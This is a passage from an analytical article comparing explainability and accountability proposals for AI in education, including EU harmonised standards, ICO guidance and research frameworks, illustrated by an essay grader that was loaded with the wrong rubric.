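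The EU's harmonised standards are meant to turn the AI Act's general requirements into technical ones. If a supplier follows such a standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which contributed to the postponement of the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

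A standard has this legal effect only once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A European edition of an ISO/IEC standard, such as the taxonomy of information about AI systems, doesn't have it automatically. Harmonised standards will also be addressed to suppliers, so a student would benefit only indirectly, for example if a standard made suppliers record which rubric a grader had used.

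A head teacher cannot rely on certification alone to show that an AI product works well. High-risk systems will have to carry the CE mark, but for education the AI Act lets suppliers check their own systems before applying it. An outside body can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, which Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck mention among the standards a school might draw on. That certificate covers how the company manages AI in general, so it does not show that a particular product, such as an essay grader, works well.

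Educational products can also earn voluntary certificates. Digital Promise, a US non-profit, introduced one for responsibly designed AI in 2024 and awards it based on evidence the supplier submits. Such a certificate can save a school some of the work of questioning suppliers, but it can't show that the school loaded the right rubric.

### One essay grader under every proposal

Suppose a secondary school uses software to grade history essays. Last year's rubric gave 20 points for comparing two sources, but this year's gives them for analysing one source in depth. Someone loads the old rubric, and a student who deserves 16 of those points for her analysis gets none. The software proposes a grade of 52 instead of 68, and her teacher confirms it.

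The table shows what would follow if the school adopted each proposal. The two British rows assume that the school is in the UK.

| Proposal | What the student would have to learn | Who must answer for the error | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI-ED | Whatever the developers decide she needs | Nobody specified | A pitfall such as an inaccurate explanation, with no measure of severity |
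| European Digital Education Hub's list | Reasons in plain language, a next step, the uncertainty and a contact | Whoever the explanation names | A missing feature, with no minimum level |
| Altukhi and Pradhan | Nothing, because the explanations are for educators | Nobody specified | Undecided until educators evaluate the application |
| PEARL | Reasons suited to her level, in a form she can adjust | Nobody specified, but records must allow tracing | A low score, with no pass mark |
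| Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck | Two main factors, one improvement and how to appeal | The school runs the appeal, while the supplier and teacher have their own duties | Worrying trends, with no limits |
| ICO and Turing guidance | The reasons and whom to ask for a review | The school | Departing from good practice, with no penalty for that alone |
| ICO draft guidance | What in her essay influenced the mark, if the teacher's check was not meaningful | The school | An explanation that isn't specific to her case |
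| Council of Europe instrument | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Harmonised standards | Nothing directly | The supplier, for its product | A product that doesn't meet the standard |
| Product certificates | Nothing directly | The supplier, to the certifier | Refusal or loss of the certificate |

Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck's message to the student would be the most likely to expose the mistake. She would read that she lost 20 points for not comparing two sources and that adding a second source would raise her mark. If she has this year's rubric, she can see at once that something is wrong, and the same message links to the appeals procedure. A message based on the European Digital Education Hub's list could be similar, as long as the reasons were true.

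A vaguer message, such as "Your analysis needs more depth", would hide the error. It is clear and suits a 15-year-old, and she would probably believe it. If it also encouraged her, it could do well on the published part of PEARL's rubric. PEARL's requirement for records would help more than its requirements for explanations, provided the records included the version of the rubric used to mark each essay. The school could then find every essay marked with the old version, including those of students who never complained.

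XAI-ED doesn't require anything that would catch the error. Showing teachers the software's rules, which educators in its nursing case study wanted to see, could help. A history teacher who saw "comparison of two sources: 20 points" at the top of the screen might notice the problem before confirming any marks.

The British draft guidance would help the student only if her teacher had confirmed the mark without really considering it. This is one reason for the statutory code to cover teacher-confirmed grades.

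### Terms, thresholds, responsibility and adoption

Of the proposals, only the European Digital Education Hub's report and Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck's paper define all four main terms, from transparency to understandability. Khosravi and colleagues define interpretability and call some learning software "scrutable", a term that reflects the effort a student needs to find out how it works. They contrast it with "transparency" and "explainability", which imply a fuller understanding than the student may gain. PEARL instead defines its own five principles, and Altukhi and Pradhan define little beyond local and global explanations. The ICO's draft defines the decisions it covers, which matters more in a dispute than a definition of explainability would.

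None of the research frameworks has a threshold that a system could fail. Khosravi and colleagues compare the problem to aviation, where people's willingness to board a plane is separate from whether the plane meets engineering standards. They argue that AI in education has nothing like aviation's inspections and standards. Ratings of trust and clarity, which make up much of the evidence for the later proposals, address only people's willingness to use a system.

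The ICO's draft requires explanations to be specific to the decision, and this requirement comes closest to a test. A school could check it by removing the names and marks from the letters it sent to two students with different marks, then asking a teacher to match each letter to an essay. If the teacher can't, the letters aren't specific enough. A correct match wouldn't prove that the reasons were true, so the school would still need to alter some essays and see whether the explanations changed, as Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck recommend.

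Several proposals identify someone responsible, but the role differs between them. The European Digital Education Hub's list requires a name and a contact. That contact could be a help desk that answers questions but can't judge a complaint, so it wouldn't be a forum in Bovens's sense. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck come closer to a forum by requiring appeals with human review. However, they also describe explainability as a shared responsibility and warn that when the supplier and the school have both adapted a system, some duties can end up with neither. Under UK data protection law, the school is normally the controller, so it can't pass a student's questions on to the supplier, and the ICO can enforce the law against a school that tries.

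Researchers outside the original groups have mostly just cited these frameworks. Bellas and colleagues take their account of education's special needs from XAI-ED and four principles of explanation from the Turing Institute. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck reuse the European Digital Education Hub's taxonomy, but they helped write the report it comes from. PEARL is too new to have much of a record, as is Altukhi and Pradhan's application. There is no sign that a ministry or exam body has required any of the five research frameworks.

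The ICO's code and the harmonised standards will depend less on goodwill, because British courts will have to consider the code and suppliers will have a strong incentive to follow standards that make it easier to show that they comply with the AI Act. Researchers who want their frameworks to reach schools would probably do better to get a fidelity test or a limit on false accusations into one of those texts than to publish another framework.
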